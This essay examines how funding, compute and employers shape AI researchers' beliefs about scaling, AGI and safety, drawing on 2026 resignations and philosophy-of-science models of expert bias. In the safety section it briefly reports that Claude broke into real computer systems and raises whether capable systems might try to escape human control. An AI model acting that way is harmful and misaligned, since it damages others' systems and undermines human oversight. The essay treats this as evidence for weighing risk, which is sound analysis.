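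The most convenient belief for a safety researcher at an AI company is that the company needs to be at the frontier to make AI safe. Amodei, quoted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), defends a version of this belief. He argues that Anthropic can raise the whole industry's standards by showing how to build AI responsibly, and that this works far better from the front. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode had listed actions that he thought contradicted the company's stated concern for safety, including computing deals worth $500 billion and the removal of a commitment to slow down, even if competitors did not, when it could not show that its models were safe. Amodei replied with a list of costly decisions, such as supporting a California safety law and delaying the release of a powerful model. His list is evidence that Anthropic gives up some profit for safety, but not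 that safety requires a place at the frontier, which is the claim that justifies the company's growth.

Some employees rejected that argument and left. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had worked for three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and said that both companies were "gambling with our lives". Coxon had helped train models and was not on a safety team. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate under the pressure of competition, though he did not call it fake. He said that colleagues who saw the dangers stayed because they expected a rival to move faster if they stopped.

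Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he left two months before he would have received any Anthropic shares. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but a warning that the company was acting irresponsibly was unlikely to raise their value. His resignation is therefore strong evidence that he was sincere, but weak evidence that he was right about the risk, because people also make sacrifices for mistaken beliefs. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep ahead of competitors, and that he worried mainly about the future. He also described a sometimes excessive fear of OpenAI and China, which helped to justify pressing on. This is a rare insider's account of how a company's position can support a convenient belief.

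Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on aligning AI with human intentions, publicly agreed with Coxon but stayed at the company. He put the chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe. These statements were awkward for Anthropic, which was about to sell shares to the public. Hubinger and Coxon had the same employer and similar beliefs about the danger, so neither the job nor the beliefs determined whether they stayed.

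AFP (2026) reported in September that workers at several major AI companies had resigned, warning of threats to human life. By early October, David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary.

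On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, whose work on neural networks helped make modern AI possible, asked safety-minded staff to leave the leading companies. Bengio (2026), in *Bengio*, admits that for years he played down colleagues' warnings, "believing what I needed to believe" so that he could continue the work he loved. Such admissions are rare, which makes this one valuable, but he may judge his old opinions too harshly now that he has abandoned them. He says the release of ChatGPT changed his mind. He was still a professor in Montreal at the time, so the change followed new evidence rather than a change of employer.

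Critics of the companies also have interests. In 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit aiming to build AI that is safe by design. He wrote that Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work, that he had a plan to raise billions more, and that it needed people. When he urged staff to leave the companies, he was therefore partly recruiting for LawZero. He acknowledged that staff had real reasons to stay, because they had far more information and resources than the public.

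If many people follow his advice, the companies will lose worried staff, much as they lost prominent researchers who doubted scaling. If 30 of a company's 100 researchers are gravely worried about its work and 20 of them resign, the share who are gravely worried falls from 30% to 12.5%.

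## What the cases share and where they differ

Resources affected what AI researchers could do in all eight cases, but they rarely determined on their own what researchers believed about intelligence. The table rates three kinds of evidence that resources shaped a belief: timing (whether the resource came before the belief), testimony (whether researchers gave the resource as a reason for the belief), and comparison (whether people with different resources held different beliefs).

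| Case | Resource | Favoured theory | Main route of influence | Evidence that resources shaped the belief | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic Theorist, 1950s | Scarce memory and speed | Thought is selective search through symbols | A familiar tool suggested parts of the theory | Timing mixed, testimony supports, comparison against | Symbolic AI led the field until the 1980s; newer systems learn how to search selectively |
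| Perceptrons, 1957–1971 | Scarce money and computers for neural networks | Symbolic AI | Few people were left to develop the rival | Timing mixed, testimony mixed, comparison mixed | Neural networks returned |
| Soviet AI, 1960s–1980s | Scarce computers; strong state demand for better management | Intelligence is control of large systems | The state's needs; official limits on what counted as AI | For computers, mostly against; for the state's needs, timing and testimony support, comparison mixed | The theory lost ground as planning gave way to markets |
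| Fifth Generation, 1982–1992 | Plentiful money | Logical inference is central to computing | The theory attracted the money, which produced evidence for it alone | Timing against, testimony mixed, comparison against | Industry did not adopt the machines |
| Return of neural networks, 1982–2012 | Scarce compute, then cheap graphics cards | Methods for small data sets, then neural networks | Researchers could not try large networks | Timing supports, testimony supports, comparison mixed | Neural networks became the basis of leading AI systems |
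| AI companies, 2015–2026 | Plentiful money and chips | More compute brings more intelligence | The belief attracted money, which produced more evidence | Timing against, testimony mixed, comparison mixed | Companies revised the theory and made large gains |
| Researchers with less compute, 2020s | Scarce chips | Doubt about scale in universities; belief in scale at DeepSeek | Believers in scale joined companies | Timing against, testimony against, comparison inconclusive | Still disputed, though the gains of 2026 count against the doubters |
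| AI safety researchers, 2000–2026 | Scarce money, then plentiful jobs and models | AGI as an ideal reasoner, then as a descendant of current models | Employers and donors chose people; available models shaped the work | Timing mixed, testimony mixed, comparison mixed | Much of the field now studies current models |

### Patterns across the cases

Limits on money and machines had a much clearer effect on which ideas researchers tried than on which ideas were true. Backpropagation was as sound in 1990 as in 2010, when graphics cards let a Swiss group use it on much larger networks. More money would not have removed the proven limits of a single-layer perceptron. Resources affected how soon evidence arrived, and in the meantime many researchers treated the lack of a result as a negative result.

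Plentiful resources can shape researchers' beliefs as much as scarce ones do. A programme with few resources may have no results to show, but a well-resourced one may produce so many that rival approaches seem to have little evidence behind them. Japan's project, for example, produced ten years of evidence about logic programming and very little about its rivals. The AI companies of 2026 know far more about large language models than about anything they might have built instead.

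Resources also explain the spread of these theories better than their origin. Logic programming existed before the Japanese government funded it, and OpenAI's founders believed in compute before they could afford much of it. The clearest exception is Simon's assumption that people think serially, which he said he had taken from computers.

How well a theory suits its supporters' machines is a poor guide to whether it is right, since theories that suited the available resources have both failed and succeeded. Inference machines had generous funding and purpose-built hardware, but almost no one used them. Neural networks suited cheap graphics cards and went on to transform AI.

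The same shortage can also accompany opposite beliefs. Many academics with few chips doubt that scale will lead to AGI, while DeepSeek, also short of chips, wants more of them. This makes it too easy to explain a belief after the fact, because a critic can say that poor researchers who doubt scale are dismissing what they cannot have, and that those who believe in it overrate what they lack. Since a shortage could explain either belief, the fact that researchers hold one of them is not evidence that the shortage caused it.

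### Why the cases give no base rate

These eight cases are well known because they are striking. Historians would have little to write about a laboratory that had a small computer and reached the same conclusions as a richer one. The cases therefore cannot show how often resources shape a theory, or how often a theory that benefits from those resources turns out to be wrong.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 research communities have worked with tight limits on their resources, and that the limits changed the beliefs of 20 of them. A historian looking for examples could still fill a long book with those 20, and the book might look much the same if the number were 600.

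The cases also overlap, so the eight in the table amount to fewer than eight independent tests. The success of symbolic AI and the defeat of the perceptron are largely the same story, and several people appear in more than one case. Vapnik worked in Moscow and then at Bell Labs, and Sutskever helped win the ImageNet contest, helped found OpenAI and later questioned scaling.

Estimating a base rate would require a list of cases chosen without regard to their outcomes. For example, a historian could take every group that received an AI grant in a given year, record its computers and budget, and find out what its members believed ten years later. Most of the results would probably be dull, but they would be useful because cases picked for their interest leave such results out.

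### How funding can change a field without changing minds

Selection effects are difficult to see in individual cases because nobody has to be biased or dishonest. The philosophers Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner published a model of this in 2017, using industry funding of medical research as their subject. It works as follows:

1. Scientists study the same question with different methods, all of them legitimate. Some methods tend to give results that suit a company.
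2. The company funds scientists who already use those methods.
3. The extra money lets these scientists publish more and train more students.
4. The students adopt their teachers' methods, so the favoured methods become more common.

In the model, the field's results drift toward the company's interests, although no scientist changes methods. Rubin, in *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium*, treats the model as a counterexample to the idea that industry money corrupts science by corrupting researchers. Conflict-of-interest rules would not stop the drift, because each scientist would have done the same kind of work without the money.

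*How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) describes Holman and Bruner's example, a class of heart drugs. Studies that measured irregular heartbeats found that the drugs worked very well. Later studies that counted deaths found that the drugs made patients considerably more likely to die. Companies had funded only the first kind of study.

The research a funder favours may be correct. Weatherall and colleagues describe how the tobacco industry supported Wilhelm Hueper, whose work convincingly linked asbestos to lung cancer. The industry valued his work because it drew attention to causes of cancer other than smoking. Similarly, a funder can support excellent work on one approach to AI and still leave the field with a distorted picture of the alternatives.

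An invented example shows how fast such a shift can happen. A field has 100 researchers, 50 using method A and 50 using method B, and each believes their own method is best. Every year 10% of each group leave, and newcomers replace them. Funders give each user of A twice as much money as each user of B, and the newcomers divide between the methods in proportion to each method's total funding.

If a is A's share of the field, A receives 2a units of money and B receives 1 − a, which makes 1 + a in total. A's share the following year is:

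0.9a + 0.1 × 2a / (1 + a)

In the first year two-thirds of the newcomers choose A, and its share rises from 50% to 51.7%, a change hardly anyone would notice. But a larger group attracts more money and so more newcomers, and A's share reaches about 65% after ten years and 77% after twenty, without anyone changing their mind. By then only about 12 of the original researchers remain, still evenly divided between the two methods.

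The size of the advantage matters. If A's users received only 20% more per head, their share after twenty years would be about 59%.

If funders began to treat both methods equally after ten years, A's share would stay at 65%, because A would still have 65% of the researchers and so attract 65% of the newcomers. This is a problem for tests based on timing, which rely on a belief weakening when the constraint behind it lifts. A majority produced by selection can persist after the constraint is gone, so a belief's persistence is weaker evidence of its merit than it seems.

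The figures would also fit a field whose funders spent more on A because it worked better. A historian would need to know why the funders preferred A and whether B ever had a comparable test.

Holman and Bruner's model shows that this process can happen, but not how often it does. In a reply to Rubin, the philosopher Dunja Šešelja compares such models to Thomas Schelling's model of housing, in which people's mild preferences about their neighbours produce segregated districts. That result holds under many different assumptions, but institutional racism may still better explain segregation in a real city. Šešelja argues that researchers need to check a model against data before they use it to guide policy.

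Holman (2021), in *What, Me Worry?*, reviews studies which found that academics who work with industry generally publish more, although in one study output fell once academics involved industry in more than 30–40% of their projects. Holman also cites research in which scientists with industry funding were twice as likely to refuse requests for data or materials. Publication counts don't measure whether a field is moving toward the truth, since a misleading paper counts as much as a sound one.

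The assumption that researchers keep their methods fits AI less well. The perceptron group at the Stanford Research Institute switched to symbolic AI, and Bengio changed his views on AI risk while keeping the same job. Selection, persuasion and new evidence probably each explain some of the agreement among AI researchers, but the historical record is too sparse to measure how much is due to selection.

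Funders and companies can also choose which results to report. Weatherall and colleagues simulated a propagandist who never invents data but reports only the studies that favor one side. If the propagandist can collect 1,000 data points, the best strategy is to run 1,000 studies of one point each and publish only those in which the better treatment failed. The published results are all real, but together they are badly misleading. AI companies seldom publish failed experiments, perhaps for ordinary commercial reasons, and outsiders who see mainly the successes face a milder form of the same problem.

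### One method or several

If selection can push a field toward one method, funders might want to protect the others. Whether they should do so depends on how hard it is to tell which method is best and how many resources each method needs before it shows results.

The philosopher Kevin Zollman studied the first question with a model developed by two economists. In the model, scientists choose between two options, such as two treatments, without knowing which is better. Each uses whichever looks better so far, sees some colleagues' results and updates their beliefs. In *The communication structure of epistemic communities* (2007), Zollman found that a community can be more reliable when its members know less about each other's results, although it then takes longer to reach a conclusion.

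This is surprising because more information normally helps. But if everyone hears about an unlucky early result, they may all abandon the better option, and then nobody collects the data that would correct the mistake.

Suppose an old method works 50% of the time and a new one 60%, but nobody knows the second figure. If a group tries the new method ten times, there is a 17% chance that it succeeds four times or fewer and looks worse than the old one. If the whole field hears of this result and gives up on the new method, it loses the better one. If three groups each run their own test before hearing from the others, the chance that all three get such a poor result is about 0.5%.

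A community needs what Zollman later called transient diversity. Its members must pursue several theories long enough to avoid dropping the best one too early, and then agree on it. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that many known methods help teams find better solutions by increasing this diversity.

Later research found that restricting communication helps mainly when there are few scientists, each study is small and the options are close in quality, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agent-Based Modeling in the Philosophy of Science* (2023). If the new method in the example worked 90% of the time, a group would see four or fewer successes in ten only about once in 7,000 tests, so diversity would hardly matter. Well-connected communities can also do better than isolated ones if something else keeps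 scientists working on rival theories, such as reluctance to give up their own.

Stubbornness can therefore help a field even when it is unreasonable in an individual. Hinton's refusal to abandon neural networks is an example, though a field full of equally stubborn people might never agree on anything. Diversity also helps when methods are hard to compare, as neural networks and support vector machines were in 1995. Few groups were comparing them, the data sets were small, and the error rates differed by less than one percentage point.

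Researchers left to themselves may not try enough different methods. Zollman (2025), in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, describes exploration as a public good. Someone who tries an unpromising method uses their own time and resources, while everyone benefits from what they learn, so each person has a reason to leave exploration to others.

The desire for credit can partly offset this. In an invented example, ten researchers can work on method A, which has a 60% chance of solving a problem, or method B, which has a 30% chance. Success with either method brings the same total credit, shared equally among those who worked on that method. If all ten choose A, each can expect 6% of the credit for a solution, but one who moved to B alone could expect 30%. Researchers will keep moving until about seven work on A and three on B. If the two methods' chances are independent, the chance that at least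 one succeeds is then 72%, compared with 60% if everyone works on A.

The philosophers Philip Kitcher and Michael Strevens developed more general versions of this argument. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the pursuit of credit divides scientific work less well when scientists know little about what others are doing or how likely each project is to succeed. AI companies' secrecy creates these conditions.

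The best argument for concentrating on one method is that a method may fail unless enough people work on it. The example assumes that three researchers have as good a chance with method B as ten would. If each method needs at least eight people to work at all, a group of seven and a group of three will both fail, and the chance of success falls from 60% to zero. Modern AI has some similar thresholds. GPT-3 could add two-digit numbers reliably, but a much smaller version could not. A funder who divided the same compute among a dozen methods might have seen none of them learn to add.

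Wu and O'Connor (2023), in *How should we promote transient diversity in science?*, point out that the mechanisms that maintain diversity can also do harm when they delay agreement on a successful theory. Zollman adds that some of these mechanisms tend to divide a community into camps that distrust each other. Researchers can keep a rival method in use without treating it as equally likely to succeed. In the simulations by Weatherall and colleagues, journalists who always reported one result for each side slowed their readers' progress toward the truth.

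Supporting several methods at once makes the most sense when small experiments can reveal something important. For example, a few more people working on the perceptron's missing training rule might have found it for little money. Concentrating resources is easier to justify when a method's value becomes clear only after a lot of spending, as happened with large language models. Small grants can keep such a method's supporters in the field, but they can't pay for a fair test of it.

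## How far to discount a belief shaped by resources

Money, machines and employers have influenced which theories of intelligence researchers developed and which ones spread. A theory that benefited in this way may still be true, and judging it only by its origin is what logicians call the genetic fallacy. The Blog of the APA's *Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy* (2021) gives an example from public health. Nazi Germany was the first country to ban smoking in public, and German scientists were among the first to find that smoking causes cancer. When Western countries later considered similar bans, the tobacco industry drew attention to this history, although who discovered the danger has no effect on how dangerous smoking is.

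A bad source is rarely evidence that a belief is false, as Klement explains in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?* (2002). A magic eight-ball, a toy that gives random answers to yes-or-no questions, is right about half the time. Learning that a belief came from one therefore removes a reason to accept the belief without giving a reason to deny it. A source counts as evidence against a belief only if it is wrong more often than right, which Klement calls being anti-reliable. One of his examples is a teenager determined to believe the opposite of everything their parents believe.

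The origin of a belief can support it more easily than refute it. Klement imagines being sure that the 2004 Olympics will be in Athens without remembering how he learned it. If the best explanation is that he read it in a newspaper, the belief is probably true. Outsiders often reason this way about AI when they infer from experts' confidence in scale that the experts have seen good evidence. If money could explain that confidence equally well, the inference is much weaker, but any evidence the experts have is as good as before.

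### Irrelevant influences

In 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen chose to study at Oxford instead of Harvard, mainly because Europe sounded more exciting. He later noticed a difference over the analytic/synthetic distinction, which separates statements that are true by definition, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", from statements whose truth depends on the world. Philosophers of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept the distinction, while those who had studied at Harvard tended to reject it. Both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen was disturbed that he might hold his view because of where he had studied.

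Some causes of a belief are also good reasons for it. In *You just believe that because*, Roger White (2010) gives the example of believing that a friend's baby is a boy because you remember that its name is Owen. Similarly, a researcher may believe in scale because they have watched larger models do better. Cohen's choice of university, by contrast, had no bearing on whether the distinction was sound.

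White doubts that such influences raise a special problem. He thinks Cohen's worry is really that other intelligent people have reached the opposite conclusion. He also warns against requiring people to find independent support for every belief. Any check relies on some of a person's own reasoning, so nobody could fully meet that requirement, and everyone would have to doubt everything.

Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, replies with a thought experiment. A volunteer watches a video, reads data on pet therapy and concludes that it helps elderly patients. The experimenters then reveal that half of the videos contained hidden images that made people misread the data in its favour. The volunteer now has a 50% chance of having misread the data and should be less confident, even if nobody disagrees about pet therapy. Although someone could have secretly influenced the experimenters too,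 there is no evidence of it, so they have no such reason for doubt.

Vavova concludes that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. An independent reason does not rely on the disputed belief or the arguments for it, so the volunteer cannot answer, "Pet therapy works, so I must have seen the harmless video." Her principle avoids White's general scepticism because people can keep a belief when they have no particular evidence of error. She accepts that it does not specify how much to revise in a given case.

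The principle is harder to apply to AI companies than to Cohen. He thought Oxford and Harvard were equally good, and their philosophers had the same arguments. Company researchers see results that professors do not, so their jobs give them evidence as well as a salary. Disagreement between insiders and outsiders is therefore not enough to show that the insiders are mistaken. Better independent reasons for doubt would include a record of failed company forecasts, or METR's finding in May 2026 that an Anthropic report had not adequately supported its conclusion.

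Many beliefs about AI are probably what Yarandi, in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, calls gray cases. In these cases, learning what influenced a belief gives someone a reason to investigate further, but does not justify giving up the belief. A company researcher, for example, might ask an outsider with no shares in the company to look for mistakes in the argument.

### Alternatives nobody has thought of

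Resources also affect which alternatives researchers think of. In *Unconceived alternatives and conservatism in science*, the philosopher Kyle Stanford (2015) argues that scientists have repeatedly failed to imagine serious rivals to their theories. His Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, gives an example from the history of mechanics. The evidence that convinced followers of Aristotle also strongly supported the theories of Descartes and Newton, which nobody had yet conceived. Stanford infers that today's best theories probably have unconceived rivals too.

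Allowing for theories nobody has thought of can lower confidence in the known ones. Suppose someone gives two theories, A and B, an equal chance and then sees a result that A made 90% likely and B only 10% likely. Confidence in A rises to 90%. If the same person had instead reserved 30% for unknown theories, leaving 35% each for A and B, and guessed that the unknown theories would make the result 45% likely, confidence in A would rise only to 65%. Nobody can calculate how likely an unknown theory makes a result, however, so the 45% is little more than a guess.

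The philosopher Philip Kitcher answers, "give us a rival explanation". He sees no reason to give up a successful theory until someone produces one. Peter Godfrey-Smith adds that scientific communities are now larger and better connected than their predecessors, so they may search for alternatives more thoroughly.

Stanford replies that modern funding has narrowed the search. Scientists who depend on grants have to persuade a panel of established colleagues before they can pursue an idea, and large projects can depart from accepted theory only as far as their most cautious members allow. Researchers under 40 received over half of the competitive grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) in 1980, but less than 17% in 2003. These figures come from medicine and don't measure how original the research was. AI companies do not depend on grant panels, and investors have given Sutskever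 and LeCun billions of dollars to try something different, but a billion-dollar training run also needs the agreement of many cautious people.

Stanford's argument is a bigger problem for theories of intelligence than for beliefs about how to reach AGI. If language models work well, several unknown theories may still explain why. A method can succeed without a correct theory behind it, as steam engines did before anyone had a sound theory of heat. An unknown method might reach AGI sooner or more cheaply, but the known one could still get there.

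### How much to lower confidence

The right discount depends on how often experts would endorse a theory if it were false. Suppose, with invented figures, that a theory has a 50% chance of being true, and that experts endorse 90% of true theories and 20% of false ones. Out of 100 true theories and 100 false ones, they would endorse 90 true and 20 false. Since 90 of the 110 endorsed theories are true, endorsement raises confidence from 50% to 82%.

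Now suppose the experts' employers profit from the theory, and this leads the experts to endorse a false one 60% of the time. They endorse 90 true theories and 60 false ones, so their endorsement raises confidence only to 60%. If they endorsed false theories 90% of the time, their endorsement would carry no information and confidence would stay at 50%. Confidence would fall below 50% only if they endorsed false theories more often than true ones, which would make them anti-reliable in Klement's sense.

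Discounting experts' endorsement of a theory moves confidence in it back towards its starting point, which need not be 50%. If only one theory in ten is true, endorsement by unbiased experts raises confidence from 10% to 33%, and endorsement by biased experts raises it to 14%. After a full discount, readers should find the theory as likely or unlikely as they did before hearing from the experts.

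It is rarely clear whether resources have biased an expert. If the chance of bias is 50%, as in Vavova's experiment, the expert would endorse a false theory 40% of the time on average. An endorsement would then raise confidence in the theory to 69%.

Agreement among colleagues can mislead even more than a single biased opinion. If ten biased experts endorsed a theory independently, confidence in it would rise from 50% to 98%. But if one pressure affected all of them, so that either all ten would endorse the theory or none would, their agreement would count as one expert's opinion and confidence would rise only to 60%. Real colleagues fall between these extremes, because they share an employer and much of their evidence but still argue with each other.

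Testimony against a person's own interest deserves more weight than testimony that serves it. In the example, a biased expert rejects a true theory 10% of the time and a false one 40% of the time, so a rejection lowers confidence by 30 points, from 50% to 20%, while an endorsement raises it by only 10. Pressure may also make experts reluctant to reject a true theory. If they rejected true theories only 2% of the time, a rejection would lower confidence to about 5%, compared with 11% for a rejection by an unbiased expert.

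Stanford relies on this kind of testimony when he quotes the officials who ran the grant system. In 2009 the acting director of the NIH, Raynard Kington, said the system probably discouraged "really transformative research". Officials have little to gain from such an admission. But Klement warns against treating courage as proof, since a politician whose position on gun control costs her donations may still be wrong. A person's interests can also be hard to identify, because someone who criticises one employer may be raising money for another.

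### Evidence that outsiders can check

The discount applies much less to results that other people can check than to what experts say. Anyone with a proof checker can check a formal proof, whoever paid for it, and academics can download and test DeepSeek's models. A company's reported benchmark score for its own model deserves less trust than these results, but more than an executive's prediction, because other people can often repeat the test later. METR's study of Anthropic also falls in between, because METR saw the evidence as an outside evaluator, but readers could not see most of what METR found informative.

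Checking a result does not correct for the choice of what to study, so sound experiments on language models may not help judge a rival approach that nobody could afford to try. Experts' opinions also add little to results a reader has already taken into account. If a researcher believes in scale because of a published benchmark, counting both the benchmark and the belief counts the same evidence twice.

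### Whether current methods will suffice with more compute

AI companies, their investors and chip makers gain most from the belief that current methods will lead to AGI with more compute, because it justifies enormous spending. But much of that belief would have good evidence even without their predictions. The computer-checked proofs of 2026 are open to inspection. The rise in AI agents' success on freelance projects is somewhat weaker evidence, because Anthropic reported the latest figure for its own model, though other researchers designed the test.

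These results show that the companies' approach has kept working on harder and more varied tasks, but we still can't tell whether it will "suffice", partly because the companies keep adding to it. If supporters count every successful addition as a current method, their belief can never be proved wrong. They could make it testable by stating now which changes would count as a new principle.

Even after a heavy discount, the belief deserves much more confidence than it did in 2020. The case is weakest where it generalizes from tasks with clear answers to nearly all intellectual work. Confidence should rise if outsiders chose an unfamiliar job, such as running a small business for a year, and a system built with today's methods learned to do it well. It should fall if companies used ten times as much compute over several years and made little progress on such work.

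### Whether AGI needs a new principle

The belief that AGI needs a new principle suits university researchers with few chips, who can hope to compete on ideas. It also suits the founders of companies that cannot match OpenAI's or Google's spending, and state-funded scientists such as Zhu Songchun who offer an alternative.

The best evidence that AGI requires a new principle does not depend on the resources of the researchers who believe it. Children learn to speak from a tiny fraction of the words that a language model needs, so a far more efficient way to learn must exist. This does not show that AGI requires one, because a model trained on trillions of tokens may not need to learn as efficiently as a child. Scores on the ARC-AGI puzzles also give the belief some support, since they rose sharply only when companies trained models to reason. But that training used reinforcement learning,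 which was an old idea, so the gain came from combining known methods rather than from a new principle.

Kitcher's demand for a specific rival is partly justified here. Critics of language models have more often described what is missing in general terms, such as an understanding of causes, than built systems that do better. But the demand is less fair than in most sciences, because it might cost billions of dollars to find out whether a rival works.

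A system based on a new principle would be strong evidence for the belief if it matched the best language models across many kinds of work with a hundredth of the compute. Supporters should lose confidence if they name a task in advance as impossible for current methods and a larger system built with those methods then does it. They should name more than one such task, because models improved quickly on ARC-AGI-3.

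### Whether automated research will close the gap

If current methods fall short, AI systems might find whatever is missing by doing AI research themselves. This belief helps the companies by giving investors a reason to expect AGI even if larger training runs stop helping. It also brings attention to forecasters and campaigners who want governments to act quickly. But a company that reports rapid automated research may have to apply stricter safety measures under its own policy, so Anthropic's announcement that it had met its threshold was partly against its interest, though it was also good publicity before a sale of shares.

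Outsiders can check less of the evidence for this belief than of the evidence for scale. METR's estimate of faster progress covers only well-specified tasks at one company, and Google DeepMind had found no significant acceleration in its own research. The forecasters who then expected AGI sooner relied heavily on METR's estimate, so their forecasts add little independent support.

The mathematical proofs are easier to check, and they show that AI can do original research when a computer can recognise a correct answer. Some AI research is like this, because a training run ends with a score. But researchers may not know for years whether a question was worth months of compute.

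This belief therefore needs a larger discount than the belief in scale. Someone who did not expect rapid automated research before November 2026 has reason to take it more seriously, but not to fully accept the most confident forecasts.

A company could help settle the question by randomly assigning some of its research teams to work for three months without its newest AI systems, with the same compute as the other teams, and letting an outside evaluator publish the results. A large difference between the teams would be much better evidence than a staff survey. Faster progress at several companies at once, without an unusual increase in compute, would also support the belief. The belief would lose support if AI kept writing more code while the pace of new discoveries stayed the same.

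### Whether safety researchers know what matters

Safety researchers gain jobs, grants and influence if people trust their judgment about which dangers and remedies matter. Their employers gain too, since customers and governments are more likely to trust a company with a respected safety team. The evidence about dangers is better than the evidence about remedies.

Some people warned about AI before they could profit from doing so, or against their own interests, which makes their warnings more credible. Anthropic sells Claude, so it was awkward for the company to admit that Claude had broken into real computer systems. The incidents show that an AI agent can cause real harm without anyone intending it. They are much weaker evidence about whether a more capable system would try to escape human control altogether.

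A warning can deserve attention even after it is discounted. Halving Hubinger's estimate of the risk of human extinction, to allow for the influence of his field, would still leave a chance of more than 5% within a decade, which is far too high to ignore.

Safety researchers' own admissions count against the belief that they know the right remedies. Hubinger has said that Anthropic still lacks a plan for superintelligence, and two leading interpretability teams have moved away from their original goal. Such admissions are a good sign of honesty, but they also mean that expert opinion on remedies can be wrong for years.

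Stanford's argument applies strongly here, because a list of dangers is useful only if it includes the ones that occur. Early safety researchers imagined an idealised reasoner and had little to say about systems trained on human writing. Their successors could be missing something equally important. That is a reason to fund people with different training, but not a reason to think AI is safe, because what they are missing may be a danger.

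Confidence in a remedy should rise if researchers can use it to find faults that someone else has secretly planted in a model, and if it still works on the next generation of models. Confidence that researchers understand the dangers should rise if they publish predictions of specific failures before a model's release and those failures then occur. It should fall if several generations of capable agents work with wide access to real systems and independent investigators find no serious incidents.

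### Sceptics and the argument about resources

People who doubt the companies' claims also have interests, so a fair reader should discount their beliefs just as much. A professor who has predicted for ten years that neural networks will stall has a reputation to protect, and people whose jobs are at risk may prefer to believe that AI cannot do their work.

A reader who discounts both sides can still reach a conclusion. Suppose an advocate with the bias in the earlier example endorses a theory, and a sceptic with an equal bias in the other direction rejects it. Their opinions cancel out, and the reader's confidence in the theory returns to 50%. If anyone can then check a result that is five times as likely if the theory is true as if it is false, that result raises confidence to 83%. This is why the gains of 2026 should matter more to a fair reader than the number of experts on either side.

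The claim that resources shape beliefs also benefits the people who make it. It gives historians and sociologists of science a larger subject, and critics of AI companies a quick way to dismiss those companies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that case studies have left many philosophers unconvinced that social or political interests decide which theories scientists accept. These philosophers agree that evidence often leaves scientists with a choice, but they doubt that interests settle it.

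A similar objection applies to Stanford's argument. Moti Mizrahi argues that people who accept Stanford's argument should, by the same reasoning, stop believing their own philosophical position, because there are probably serious objections to it that nobody has thought of. He considers this result absurd, but supporters could accept part of it by holding their position with less confidence.

The dates of grants, the prices of computers and the number of operations in a training run can be looked up or calculated, so accepting them takes little trust in anyone. They are much better evidence of what researchers could afford to try than of why they believed what they did. Nobody has measured how often AI experts endorse a false theory that suits their employer, so the size of the effect on belief is unknown, and the 60% in the calculation is invented. If the pressure raised the rate only from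 20% to 30%, an endorsement would still bring confidence to 75%, compared with 82% if the experts were unbiased.
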